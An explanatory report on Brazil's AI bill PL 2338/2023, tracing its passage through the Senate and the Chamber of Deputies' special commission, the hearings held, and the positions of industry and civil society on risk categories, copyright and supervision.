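# Hugo Motta's special commission on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

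## The Senate's AI bill and Motta's decision to create a special commission

PL 2338/2023 is a bill for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Senate wrote it and passed it on 10 December 2024. Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber of Deputies, created a special commission to examine it on 4 April 2025. The bill was still before the Chamber in October 2026.

The Chamber of Deputies (Câmara dos Deputados), the 513-member lower house of Brazil's Congress, reviews every bill that the Senate passes. Standing committees, which are permanent and each cover a fixed subject such as labour or transport, do most of that work. A special commission is a temporary committee that reviews a single bill in their place. One of its members, the rapporteur, writes a report (parecer) on the bill, usually with a new version of the text. The commission votes on the report, and the bill then goes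 to the plenary, where the full Chamber debates and votes on it.

### The Chamber's earlier bill

The Chamber of Deputies had already passed its own AI bill in 2021. PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, relied more on principles than on specific duties. The text reproduced by the legal news site ConJur (2023) calls for technical and organisational safety measures, but takes account of economic viability and the means reasonably available at the time. Its transparency provision covers the general criteria that guide a system only where there is potential for relevant risk to fundamental rights, and even then it protects trade secrets.

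According to Zanatta and Rielli's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), much of the private sector wanted a law of this kind in 2021 and 2022. Their research group, Data Privacy Brasil, argued in Senate hearings that a law without specific rules for the most dangerous uses would be ineffective.

PL 21/2020 had its first reading in the Senate on 3 February 2022, as the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) records, but it went no further. That year a commission of jurists, led by the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, drafted a different text. In 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as PL 2338/2023. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion piece of the time, counted at least four AI bills in the Senate. On 15 August 2023 the senators created a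 temporary committee to examine these bills, on Pacheco's motion, according to the report by its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes.

The committee approved Gomes's version on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. The political news site Congresso em Foco reported that the vote was symbolic, meaning individual votes are not recorded, and named three senators who objected. The official record, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists a fourth, Magno Malta. In the same sitting, the Senate shelved seven other AI bills as superseded, including PL 21/2020.

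### What the Senate text contains

Zanatta and Rielli give a detailed account of the committee's text of 5 December. Their account also applies to the text the Chamber received, because the Senate plenary made only one drafting change, in article 44, and rejected every other amendment that senators had not withdrawn. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Zanatta and Rielli are not neutral, since their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the jurists' draft and campaigned for the bill. This affects their judgements of the text more than their description of its clauses.

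The bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans systems of "excessive risk", places heavier duties on high-risk systems and leaves the rest under general rules. A report in Congresso em Foco (2025) listed four levels, from minimal to unacceptable, but those labels are commonly used for the European Union's AI Act and do not match Zanatta and Rielli's reading. Before putting a system on the market, a company may carry out a simplified preliminary assessment to determine the system's risk level itself.

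The bans are in article 13. They cover:

- systems that induce people to behave in ways that harm their health, safety or rights, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities to do so;
- prediction of whether someone will commit a crime from their personality or past behaviour;
- systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material;
- illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by public authorities for access to services;
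- autonomous weapons;
- real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces.

The last of these has wide exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in criminal investigations with a judge's prior authorisation. They may also use it to find victims or missing people, to recapture fugitives, to carry out arrest warrants, and against people caught in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison. Data Privacy Brasil opposed the provision throughout 2024. In the reading of Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, the list as a whole can be added to but not reduced.

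The bill imposes heavier duties on high-risk systems, which are those used for certain purposes that could affect people's rights or safety. Zanatta and Rielli list twelve such uses, including hiring and dismissal, admission to schools and universities, access to welfare benefits, medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles, help to judges in establishing facts or applying the law, and decisions on who may enter the country. Many have qualifiers. For example, a system for selecting students counts only if it is a determining factor in the decision. The authorities can add new uses later. The bill kept this power despite what Zanatta and Rielli describe as pressure to loosen it, possibly with the federal government's support.

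The bill gives everyone affected by an AI system three rights, whatever the risk level: to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. For high-risk systems, it adds the rights to an explanation of the decision, to contest it and to have a human review it. The explanation has to be free and in plain language, but trade secrets can restrict it. The bill also ties all three of these additional rights to the state of the art, so a company could argue that current technology does not allow a fuller answer.

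Under the bill, companies' main duty is the algorithmic impact assessment. Anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk system must analyse its risks and benefits for fundamental rights, set out measures against the harms and check whether those measures work. Companies may choose their own method above that minimum. Later regulation would set when they must share the assessment with an authority. A separate rule requires an identifier in synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, at any risk level, so that people can check where the content came from.

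The bill requires developers and distributors to pay rights holders for protected works used in training, according to Congresso em Foco. It makes exceptions for research, journalism and education if the works come from a legitimate source and the use is non-commercial and does not harm the authors' rights, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. Using a person's image or voice requires prior consent.

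The Senate's text creates the SIA, a national enforcement system that links the existing regulators of telecoms, health products, aviation, banking and other sectors. The data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinates it. The senators had first considered a single central authority but dropped the idea. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million reais for each infringement (for a company, up to 2 per cent of its revenue).

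### Why an amended bill returns to the Senate

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies for review under article 65 of the Constitution. If the Chamber approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president of the Republic for signature. If the Chamber rejects it, the bill is shelved. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which has the final word on the changes.

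If the senators had written their new text into PL 21/2020, the Chamber, as the originating house, would have had the last say over Brazil's AI law. Instead, they put the text into a Senate bill, PL 2338/2023, and shelved the Chamber's. The Senate can therefore restore the text it passed even if deputies rewrite the whole bill. Deputies who wanted a law quickly had a reason to leave the text alone, since even a small substantive amendment would send the bill back to the Senate.

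### Motta's office and the act of 4 April

Hugo Motta is a Republicanos deputy from the northeastern state of Paraíba. On 1 February 2025 the Chamber elected him its president with 444 of the 499 votes cast, for a term ending in 2027. The Chamber received the Senate's AI bill six weeks later.

The president seldom votes in the plenary, and the power of the office comes from its control over procedure. Under article 17 of the internal rules (Câmara dos Deputados, 1989, as amended), the president refers bills to committees and, after consulting the party leaders, appoints special commissions and draws up the monthly agenda. He also sets the order of business for each sitting. A bill with a finished report can therefore wait a long time if the president does not schedule it.

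Motta announced the commission on a Friday, 18 days after the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber. Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that it would have 34 full members and 34 alternates, that party leaders would nominate them, and that Motta would then set a date for the first meeting. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) formally created the commission under article 34, item II, of the rules, with 33 full seats plus one. The rules require the extra seat, which rotates among parties too small to earn a place. A second act, dated 29 April and published on 6 May, named most of the members and called them to a first meeting on 20 May.

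### Three routes through the Chamber

Motta could in principle have sent the bill through the ordinary route, in which standing committees consider a bill one after another and each gives an opinion only on its own subject. The Constitution and Justice Committee checks whether the bill is lawful, and the Finance Committee checks it if public money is involved. Each committee has its own chair, rapporteur and backlog of bills, so a bill on many subjects can take years and accumulate several conflicting versions.

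A special commission replaces that sequence with one body and one report. Under article 34, it judges both the bill's merits and its admissibility, meaning the legal and budgetary checks that the two committees just named would otherwise carry out. This is quicker in theory, but a single rapporteur drafts the whole text, and the committees that know the individual subjects have no formal say.

The third route is urgency, a fast-track procedure that lets the plenary vote without waiting for committees to finish. One third of the deputies (171), leaders who represent that many, or two thirds of the members of a committee responsible for reviewing the bill's merits can request it. If the plenary approves the request, the bill goes to the top of the agenda at the next sitting. Committees that have not reported can ask for up to two more sittings. Debate then starts with or without their opinion,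 and the Chamber's president can name a rapporteur to give one orally on the floor. Under a stronger form of urgency, an absolute majority of the Chamber, 257 deputies, can bring a bill to a vote on the same day.

Deputies can combine urgency with either of the other two routes, since they can call for it after a committee has begun work and cut that work short. In the Senate, the procedure only shortened the last step for PL 2338/2023, because senators approved urgency on 5 December 2024, the day their committee finished with the bill. In the Chamber, the bill started with priority, an intermediate status that the rules give to every bill from the Senate. Priority ranks below urgency and does not let the plenary skip the committees.

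### How much of the referral was Motta's choice

Article 34, item II, provides for a special commission when a bill falls within the competence of more than four committees that must give an opinion on its merits. Article 139 prohibits sending a bill to more than four merit committees and requires the president to apply article 34 when more are competent.

The rules also list each committee's subjects, and the Senate text covers subjects belonging to at least five committees. Copyright belongs to Culture, hiring and dismissal to Labour, autonomous vehicles to Transport, data and digital networks to Communication, and the use of AI by federal agencies to Administration and Public Service. Even without counting health, education or public security, PL 2338/2023 comfortably exceeds the current threshold. Santos (2017), a student thesis on special commissions, gives the earlier threshold as more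 than three committees, which the Chamber raised in 2023.

The special commission looks close to compulsory, though there is some room for doubt because the Chamber's president decides how many committees should consider the bill's merits. The articles on referral do not specify how much a bill must concern a committee's subject for that committee to be included, and Motta's act does not name the committees he had in mind. A president who wanted the standing committees to handle the bill could have called labour or transport incidental and counted only four committees. That would have been a strained reading of a bill with so many subjects, and any deputy could have disputed the referral, with an appeal to the plenary.

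Motta had discretion over when the commission would start and, later, when its work would reach the plenary. According to Congresso em Foco, he also chose the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, although the rules give that task to a commission's chair.

Motta does not seem to have explained the decision in public. The act contains only the legal citation, and Congresso em Foco's report of the announcement includes no statement from him. His predecessor, Arthur Lira, did give reasons in October 2024, when he moved a bill on amnesty for people involved in the riots of 8 January 2023 from the Constitution and Justice Committee to a special commission. According to the news site JM Notícia, he cited the importance of the subject and its consequences for fundamental rights. The committee had been due to vote on the bill that week, so the case also shows that a president of the Chamber can use a special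 commission to take a bill away from a committee that is about to decide. No standing committee was about to vote on PL 2338/2023 when Motta acted.

A month later, Luísa Canziani, the deputy who would chair the commission, came closest to giving a reason. She told Congresso em Foco (2025) that the Chamber wanted a more technical and plural debate that included developers and business. This explains why deputies did not simply approve the Senate's text under urgency, but not why Motta chose a special commission over standing committees, which can also hold hearings.

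## The commission's members, hearings and seminars

The special commission held its first meeting on 20 May 2025. Luísa Canziani of the centrist PSD chaired it, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right PP was its rapporteur.

Canziani, a 29-year-old lawyer from the southern state of Paraná, was in her second term. She had been rapporteur of the Chamber's 2021 AI bill, PL 21/2020, and had chaired its science and technology committee in 2023. She told Congresso em Foco that deputies had written the 2021 text before ChatGPT and generative AI became prominent, but that some of the bill's ideas were still usable.

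Ribeiro's main qualification was that he had been rapporteur of Brazil's tax reform, a large and contested bill that Congress approved in 2023. Motta picked him, and both represent Paraíba. Canziani described him as a conciliator who would give way on some points to improve the text.

Reginaldo Lopes, the second vice-chair, belongs to President Lula's Workers' Party (PT), and Gustavo Gayer, the third, belongs to the opposition Liberal Party (PL) of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Parties hold seats on the Chamber's committees in proportion to their size, so neither party could pass a report alone.

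### What Canziani wanted to change

In her interview with Congresso em Foco, published on 7 May, Canziani proposed dividing the debate by economic sector into farming, health, industry, and trade and services.

She said the Senate text's provisions on risk management and copyright needed another look, and she questioned whether an AI law should deal with copyright at all. In both cases, she worried that small and medium-sized developers might be unable to afford to comply. She also doubted that Brazil needed new rules on liability, since the Civil Code and the consumer protection code already cover much of it.

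Canziani ruled out using the bill to regulate digital platforms such as social networks. Article 77 of the Senate text already leaves the moderation and recommendation of online content to separate legislation, so on this point she was defending the Senate's approach. Her other suggestions were all for a lighter law than the Senate's.

### The work plan and the actual hearings

The commission settled its programme on 27 May. The *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) set out ten hearing dates between June and September, followed by five regional seminars and an international one. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), a study for Data Privacy Brasil, gives the dates of all the hearings held except the one on 10 September, which has an official transcript.

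| Theme | Planned dates | Actual dates |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of AI and models of regulation | 10 June | 10 and 17 June |
| Fundamental rights and new technologies | 17 June, 8 July | 8 July |
| Governance, including the SIA | 15 July | 6 August |
| Competitiveness of Brazilian AI | 5 August | 12 August |
| Infrastructure, funding and regulatory sandboxes | 12 and 19 August | 19 and 26 August |
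| Generative AI and copyright | 26 August, 2 September | 2, 9 and 10 September |
| Public services and critical infrastructure | 9 September | 16 and 30 September |

(A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies can test products under relaxed rules.)

The commission held twelve hearings instead of the planned ten and finished them three weeks late. Copyright took up more dates than any other theme, while fundamental rights was given one date instead of two.

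The commission also departed from Canziani's idea of a debate by economic sector, grouping requests for hearings under parts of the bill. The hearing of 10 September, for example, combined eight requests from six deputies. Deputies had asked for hearings on health, education and farming, according to a list of requests from late May (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), but none of these became a separate theme.

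Rodrigues and colleagues also count twelve hearings, but they include the meeting of 27 May, at which members discussed the work plan without outside guests, and leave out the hearing of 10 September. The Chamber numbers all the commission's meetings in one series, starting with the opening meeting of 20 May, so the 10 September hearing was the 12th meeting but only the tenth hearing with guests.

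### Who spoke at the hearings

Data Privacy Brasil both observed the commission and took part in it. Its co-director Bruno Bioni spoke at the hearing of 10 June, and in September the organisation submitted its proposals to the deputies in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). Rodrigues and colleagues state that their study does not express the organisation's position, but they conclude by calling for a law centred on fundamental rights. The study's speaker counts are easier to check than its commentary because it names the speakers.

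The researchers followed the hearings, summarised each speech and assigned each speaker to one of four sectors, using the affiliation on the Chamber's list. They averaged the percentages from the 11 hearings with guests that they covered. The table compares their published figures with a simple count of the 71 speakers they name, then adds the seven speakers from 10 September.

| Sector | Published share | Speakers named | With 10 September |
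|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% | 24 | 24 (31%) |
| Government | 27.7% | 21 | 22 (28%) |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 14 | 19 (24%) |
| Academia | 15% | 12 | 13 (17%) |

The published shares add up to less than 100 per cent, apparently because of an error in the figure for academia. Under the researchers' own method, academia's share is 17.6 per cent.

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the private sector predominated at the expense of academia and civil society. It was the largest group, but the size of its lead depends on how speakers are classified. Their civil society category includes speakers from three industry associations: Pró-Música Brasil (record companies), SNEL (book publishers) and Conexis (telecom operators). Counting those three speakers as private raises the sector's share to 35 per cent of all 78. Within the private sector, record companies and technology companies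 wanted opposite things on copyright.

The imbalance is clearer in individual hearings. Four of the six speakers on competitiveness came from companies and business associations, and the other two came from government. No civil society representative spoke at that hearing or at the two on infrastructure, although the work plan had listed civil society among the guests for both themes. By contrast, four of the five speakers on copyright on 9 September were from civil society, according to the study's classification.

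The main topics were the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres and other infrastructure, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty and AI governance. Speakers disagreed about whether Brazil needed a new regulator or should strengthen the ANPD and the telecoms agency, Anatel. They also disagreed about whether developers should pay for works used in training or only for commercial use of the results.

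Rodrigues and colleagues also looked for topics that the Senate had barely explored, by checking ideas from the hearings against the Senate committee's final report. They highlight three:

- the relation between federal and state policies on digital sovereignty, with the state of Piauí's own AI model as the example;
- public computing infrastructure that startups and small companies could share;
- digital bioethics committees, modelled on the committees that review medical research in Brazil.

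An idea's absence from the report is weak evidence that senators had never discussed it. The study also describes proposals without naming who made them, which makes some look more widely shared than they may have been. For instance, it lists a clause on technological neutrality and a "safe harbour" for companies that follow international standards. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, records that IBM's representative proposed both on 16 September.

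### The hearing of 10 September 2025

The Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the official transcript, records seven guests at the hearing on generative AI, copyright and information integrity. Each had up to ten minutes to speak. One came from the federal government, one from a university and five from associations and non-profit organisations. No company spoke, though Meta had taken part in the copyright hearing of 2 September.

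João Brant, secretary for digital policy in the presidency's communications office, described information integrity as everyone being able to find reliable and accurate information. The Senate text lists it as one of the law's foundations, and Brant wanted to keep it there without turning the bill into a law on disinformation. He asked deputies to concentrate on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) that involve fraud or other crimes. Among other things, he suggested banning intimate deepfakes made without consent and explicitly protecting satire and parody. He also argued that AI providers should bear some responsibility, because a social network may not know that a video is fake, but a generative system receives a direct request to make it.

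Bia Barbosa of the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders went further. She wanted the law to classify systems that give people access to news as high-risk and to oblige providers to prevent harmful deepfakes. She also wanted article 77 dropped. She said senators had removed content moderation and recommendation from the text in late 2024 under pressure from platforms. Restoring them would have brought in the subject Canziani had ruled out in May. Even Pedro Uczai, a PT deputy sympathetic to the speakers, suggested dealing with AI before regulating social networks.

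On copyright, three speakers asked the commission to keep the Senate's rule that developers pay for protected works. Antônio Paulo Santos of the journalists' federation, Fenaj, said Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, a fall of 18 per cent. Most of that period came before generative AI, so the figure shows that the profession was already fragile and does not measure AI's effect on it. Carla Egydio, for an association of 155 digital news outlets, wanted collective bargaining because otherwise only large rights holders could negotiate. Victor Drummond of Interartis, which represents actors, said 1,200 of its 3,000 artists had asked it for 600 reais each to buy food during the pandemic. He saw payments through such associations as a way to support performers whose past work helps AI to replace them.

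Sérgio Branco of the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS) in Rio de Janeiro warned that the rule might produce no payments. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a copyright claim falls under the law of the country where the author seeks protection, so a Brazilian author whose books a company uses for training abroad must sue there, under that country's rules. If training in Brazil becomes too expensive, Branco argued, companies will train their models where they owe nothing, and Brazil will also lose the development work. He preferred to allow text and data mining freely, with payment when authors opt out or when works require a licence. He also pointed out that, under the bill, payment goes to rights holders, who are often publishers or record companies rather than authors.

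Brant replied that companies could also move training abroad under an opt-out system. He added that rights holders in the European Union reported poor results from opting out because they had little power against the companies. Branco agreed that the problem was not simple but still wanted flexible rules for training. Brant's objection shows that an opt-out system would not remove the incentive to leave, but the incentive could still be weaker than under a general duty to pay, which would probably cost developers more.

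Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, raised a technical problem with both approaches. The Senate's copyright rules focus on training, when a developer collects data and can list what it contains. Many AI products now also search the web while answering a question, so a news article can shape an answer without appearing in the training data. A developer cannot list such sources in advance. Cortiz said that tracing an answer to particular works is very hard when a model relies only on its training, but feasible when it consults sources live. He gave the example of ProRata, a chatbot that shows what percentage of an answer comes from each source.

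He also criticised the bill for calling the developers, distributors and deployers of a system "AI agents", a term the industry now uses for software that acts with some autonomy. Two other academics, Dora Kaufman and Virgílio Almeida, made the same complaint on 16 September, according to Carneiro and Fernandes.

Ribeiro was most definite about terminology, saying that his team was studying the definitions and that "unacceptable" might describe the banned systems better than "excessive risk". He noted the requests on high-risk systems and article 77 but committed to neither. On deepfakes, he stressed the role of the person who gives the command and suggested that better identification of users might help, but made clear that this was not a decision about his text.

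On copyright, Ribeiro mostly asked questions, such as how anyone would charge for the use of works in AI training, and whether developers would license only famous works and leave small creators with nothing. When asked to deal with search engines and journalism, he admitted that he did not know how. Uczai, who was chairing by then, urged the organisations to turn their arguments into draft clauses, and Ribeiro joked that he would love to receive the text ready-made.

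Ribeiro also said that generative AI had not existed when the bill was conceived. At a business event on 30 September, he said the technology had completely changed the view people held when the discussions began (Correio Braziliense, 2025). This fairly describes most of the jurists' work in 2022, but it is a weaker reason to reopen the version the Senate passed in December 2024, which defines generative AI and contains rules for it.

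### The regional seminars

The regional seminars began on 10 October. Rodrigues and colleagues report that Canziani presented them as a chance to explore successful uses of AI in Brazil. But much of the discussion at the two later seminars in Goiânia and Fortaleza was about the bill, which speakers attacked from opposite directions.

Gayer opened the Goiânia seminar on 7 November. According to Carneiro and Fernandes's summary, four of the five main speakers criticised the burdens in the Senate text. Eliomar Lima, a professor at the Federal University of Goiás, said the text protected people well but did little for innovation, and that large companies would cope with its costs more easily than small ones. Rodolfo Fücher of the software association ABES compared it unfavourably with PL 21/2020. OpenAI's representative warned against rigid legislation and said the copyright rules could hold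 back the training of Brazilian models.

The deputy Luizianne Lins led a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November with trade unionists, academics and digital-rights campaigners. Carneiro and Fernandes list IBM as the only company among the main speakers. Several speakers wanted stronger protection for workers and tighter control of data centres' water and energy use. Júlio Araújo, a linguist at the Federal University of Ceará, argued that algorithmic impact assessments should break down their data by race, gender and territory, since overall figures can hide discrimination.

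André Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede rejected the charge that the bill was too rigid, saying it was more flexible than the European model. He wanted a vote before lobbying intensified in the 2026 election year. The work plan gave Ribeiro until the following day to finish his report.

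## What industry and civil society wanted changed

Industry had won changes to the bill before it reached the Chamber, the largest of which concerned workers. On 28 November 2024 Eduardo Gomes, the Senate rapporteur, issued a version without the rules to contain mass layoffs and without workers' right to take part in algorithmic impact assessments. He kept only an instruction to the authorities to write guidelines with the Ministry of Labour on matters such as job losses, training and collective agreements. According to Zanatta and Rielli, he made the cuts in response to requests from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). In this dispute, the CNI and Fiesp, the São Paulo industry federation, opposed the union federation CUT and Fenadados, which represents IT workers.

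Data Privacy Brasil backed Gomes's report in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (3 December 2024) despite the cuts, which it called a setback for workers' rights and for the protection from automation that the Constitution promises. The Centrais Sindicais, Brazil's union federations, also endorsed the bill while it was in the Senate, in an undated note.

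Gomes made further cuts in early December. He deleted a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights before release. He also removed risks to information integrity and free expression from the criteria for adding high-risk uses, and inserted article 77 on content moderation. Brasil de Fato quoted the opposition leader, Marcos Rogério, as happy with the result. André Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede thought the changes on information integrity weakened the text. He had already complained to Brasil de Fato that many binding rules had become "good practices".

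Industry did not get everything it wanted, because Gomes rejected Rogério's amendments to delete the copyright rules and the remaining provisions on workers. When Gomes presented his report on 5 December, he cited support from Fiesp, the banking federation Febraban and the private health confederation CNSaúde, as well as from Coalizão Direitos na Rede. Large business groups and digital-rights campaigners therefore backed the same compromise, although Zanatta and Rielli do not name the CNI among its supporters. In the Chamber, both industry and the campaigners asked deputies to reopen the compromise.

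### Risk categories and the cost of compliance

Rodrigo Pastl Pontes presented the CNI's case at the hearing of 12 August 2025. In his slides, *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema* (2025), he asked deputies to regulate only high-risk and excessive-risk uses. He also wanted fewer requirements such as the algorithmic impact assessment, and looser rules for off-the-shelf software and for AI in products that other regulations already cover. He objected to the principles of precaution and prevention, which he considered unsuitable imports from environmental law. In his view, the Senate text would raise costs, drive away investment and leave Brazilians as consumers of other countries' technology.

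Pontes illustrated his argument with driver-assistance systems, automated factory vehicles and a robot that weeds fields. He wanted the law to focus on dangerous uses instead of the technology they share. The Senate text already largely does this. For example, it classifies autonomous vehicles as high-risk only in public areas and only where they pose a significant risk of physical injury, so a factory vehicle or a weeding robot would probably fall outside that category.

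His complaint that the bill covers low-risk systems has a similar weakness. CGI.br helps steer Brazil's internet policy and has members from government, business, academia and civil society. In a technical note of March 2026, it found that systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose carry few obligations beyond the three rights that apply at every risk level, and other laws already require much of what those rights involve. Most companies would therefore gain little from the exclusion the CNI wanted. It would matter more to developers of generative AI, who have extra duties under the bill even when their systems are not high-risk.

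Brasscom, an association of technology companies, wanted a light and adaptable law. In its presentation of 10 June, *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), it urged deputies to look beyond Europe to Japan, India and South Korea. It also asked them to define risk more carefully before classifying uses, and to consider how likely each harm was. The Senate text already requires the authorities to weigh likelihood and severity when they add a high-risk use. Brasscom's criticism applies better to the twelve uses that senators listed themselves, although several of those count as high-risk only where the risk is significant.

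Digital-rights groups wanted the categories to be stricter. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) contains draft amendments, and a covering letter from Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), dated 7 August, asked the commission for a meeting. The coalition wanted deputies to:

- ban live facial recognition for public security, with no exceptions;
- ban emotion recognition outside clinical treatment, and ban the use of profiling to predict offences;
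- put credit scoring and large-scale content recommendation back on the high-risk list;
- remove the words "with the purpose of" from the list of bans.

The coalition argued that the current text would let a company offer a tool capable of generating child sexual abuse material as long as it had not built the tool for that purpose. The coalition also found a gap in the rules on facial recognition. The Senate text permits certain police uses as exceptions to a ban but does not assign them a risk level, so it is unclear which safeguards apply. On credit scoring, the consumer group Idec (2024) had made the same request to senators in May 2024. The coalition argued that biased scores can shut people out of credit, on which other rights may depend.

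The most important disagreement for enforcement may be whether article 12 should require companies to assess a system's risk level before putting it on the market. The Senate text uses "may", while the coalition and CGI.br both wanted "must". CGI.br pointed out that the whole law depends on this step, because a company that skips it may not know that its system is high-risk or even banned. It had in mind a short check against the legal criteria, much simpler than an algorithmic impact assessment. The European Union already requires providers to document their reasons when they decide that a system in one of its listed high-risk areas is not high-risk.

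The coalition anticipated the objection that a compulsory check would hold back innovation, and noted that the bill exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. It would also let sector regulators simplify or waive the check for small companies and startups, while CGI.br would let them only simplify it.

Priscila Ferreira, a lawyer who specialises in digital law, argued in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) on 26 May that startups cannot easily tell how the law would classify them. By her figures, about 1,400 Brazilian startups use AI as their core technology. She cited the European Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, while 33 per cent of European startups surveyed expected their products to be. The first figure is a share of systems and the second a share of startups, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest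 that young companies are unsure how their products would be classified.

Ferreira's argument about fines is weaker. She called the maximum fine of 50 million reais a death sentence for a startup that has raised 10 to 50 million. But the bill also limits a company's fine to 2 per cent of its revenue, so a startup with revenue of 5 million reais would face at most 100,000 reais per infringement. She also linked a 15 per cent fall in European AI venture capital in 2024 partly to worries about regulation, although by her own account the EU only began to implement its law in 2025.

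Companies and consumer groups disagree more directly about liability. Strict joint liability would let a victim claim from any company in the supply chain without proving fault. Ferreira warned that it could make a small retailer liable for faults in a tool it had merely hired, a concern she attributed to the software association ABES and to ABIACOM, another business association. Idec had asked senators to apply this regime to all AI systems, because the companies involved know far more about the systems than the people affected do. Pontes wanted each company's duties to match its role in the chain. That would protect the retailer, but a victim might then have to work out which company caused the damage.

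The Senate text would give small companies some relief. CGI.br lists special deadlines for explaining decisions, different criteria for startups that develop Brazilian technology, and simplified regimes for some research and public-interest projects. But regulators would write the details later, so a startup cannot yet calculate its costs. The coalition opposed lighter rules for small companies that sell high-risk systems. It feared that large groups would avoid the obligations during development by letting small companies build such systems and then buying them.

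### Copyright and payment for training data

The copyright rules in articles 62 to 66 were a compromise too. In April 2024 the creative industries had asked senators for more, in a letter published by Pró-Música Brasil (2024), the record companies' association. They wanted developers to get permission before using protected works, pay for them and be open about what their datasets contained. They also wanted the law to deny intellectual property protection to AI-generated content. In December actors and musicians, including Fernanda Torres, Chico Buarque and Caetano Veloso, signed another letter to senators.

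The Senate's text entitles rights holders to payment and a published summary of the works used, but it does not generally require developers to get permission first. Rights holders can prohibit uses that conflict with their interests, and they can negotiate payment collectively. The payment must reflect the developer's size.

Artists, publishers and news organisations mostly defended this text in the Chamber. According to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript of the 10 September 2025 hearing, Victor Drummond of Interartis called it a middle way that suited AI companies better than existing law. He said there would be millions of lawsuits if rights holders fully enforced the current law. Carla Egydio of the digital news association Ajor warned that the dispute would go to the courts if deputies removed the section. She delivered a letter from 40 organisations in the Frente IA Responsável, an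 alliance of creative and journalism groups.

Egydio argued that AI already replaces some journalism. Search engines now answer queries with summaries, and she cited international research in which about 40 per cent of people clicked on none of the links. She answered the objection that payment would hurt Brazilian developers by saying that the main users of this content are large foreign companies that can afford it. She suggested that public policy could make a varied library of licensed Brazilian content available to small developers.

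According to Rodrigues and colleagues, most technology companies at the hearings said that licensing works in advance on such a scale was impractical. The companies proposed an electronic opt-out, for example through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that automated programs should not collect. Payment would depend on the commercial use of AI outputs or go through a collective scheme. The opt-out would cost developers little, but it would put the burden on creators and would not help an author whose work appears on someone else's website. Payment based on outputs would also face the tracing problem that Diogo Cortiz described.

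Industry groups differed on what should replace the Senate's rules. Pontes wanted the law to allow training on Brazilian works on terms that kept development viable, because he feared greater dependence on foreign AI. Brasscom wanted to leave copyright to existing legislation, which could hurt developers. The current copyright law requires an author's prior permission for reproduction, and Sérgio Branco of ITS told deputies that speakers still disagreed about whether training reproduces a work. If Brazilian courts decided that it does, developers would need permission, rather than only having to pay.

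Branco also proposed narrower changes. He wanted the rules to distinguish AI that produces text or images from technical uses, such as those of medical or climate databases, which rarely compete with the original. He also wanted the law to state that AI output infringes copyright when it substantially reproduces a protected work, even if the training was lawful. This would protect authors from close copies without settling whether they should be paid for the use of their work in training.

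In March 2026, CGI.br supported keeping the bill's copyright section but accepted that later regulation could fill in the details. The question was still open that July, when the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers' (IAB) *Indicação 76/2026* addressed the possibility that the Chamber would delete the section.

### Who should supervise AI

In the Senate, business had won much of the argument over who should supervise AI. In a November 2023 note, ABES (2023) favoured regulation by sector and warned that a central agency would take a long time to deal with each one. Its example was civil aviation, where the regulator, ANAC, had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances since 2006. ABES argued that ANAC was better placed than a new body to oversee AI in aviation. In 2024 senators replaced the planned central authority with the SIA, which relies on existing regulators.

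Brasscom and the CNI wanted to go further. In June 2025 Brasscom asked for existing agencies to apply the law sector by sector, and for deputies to rely on the consumer, civil and criminal codes where these already covered a problem. Two months later Pontes proposed that the central authority only coordinate, while sector regulators handled technical rules and inspections. He also wanted sector rules to prevail over general ones, and protection against two authorities punishing the same conduct.

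Coalizão Direitos na Rede answered that sector regulators already had the leading role in their own markets. Under article 16, they decide the technical questions about high-risk uses there, and the affected industries can comment. The ANPD's task is to keep the law's application consistent. The two sides therefore had fairly similar positions on sectors such as aviation, banking and telecoms.

They were further apart on activities that have no such regulator. The Senate text lets the ANPD make rules for these. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk under the bill, but no agency oversees recruitment as ANAC oversees aviation. If the ANPD could only coordinate, it would be unclear who should write and enforce AI rules for employers. Giving sector rules priority could also let a lenient regulator weaken rights the general law grants to everyone. Zanatta and Rielli warned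 in December 2024 that opponents might try to strip the SIA of its power to intervene.

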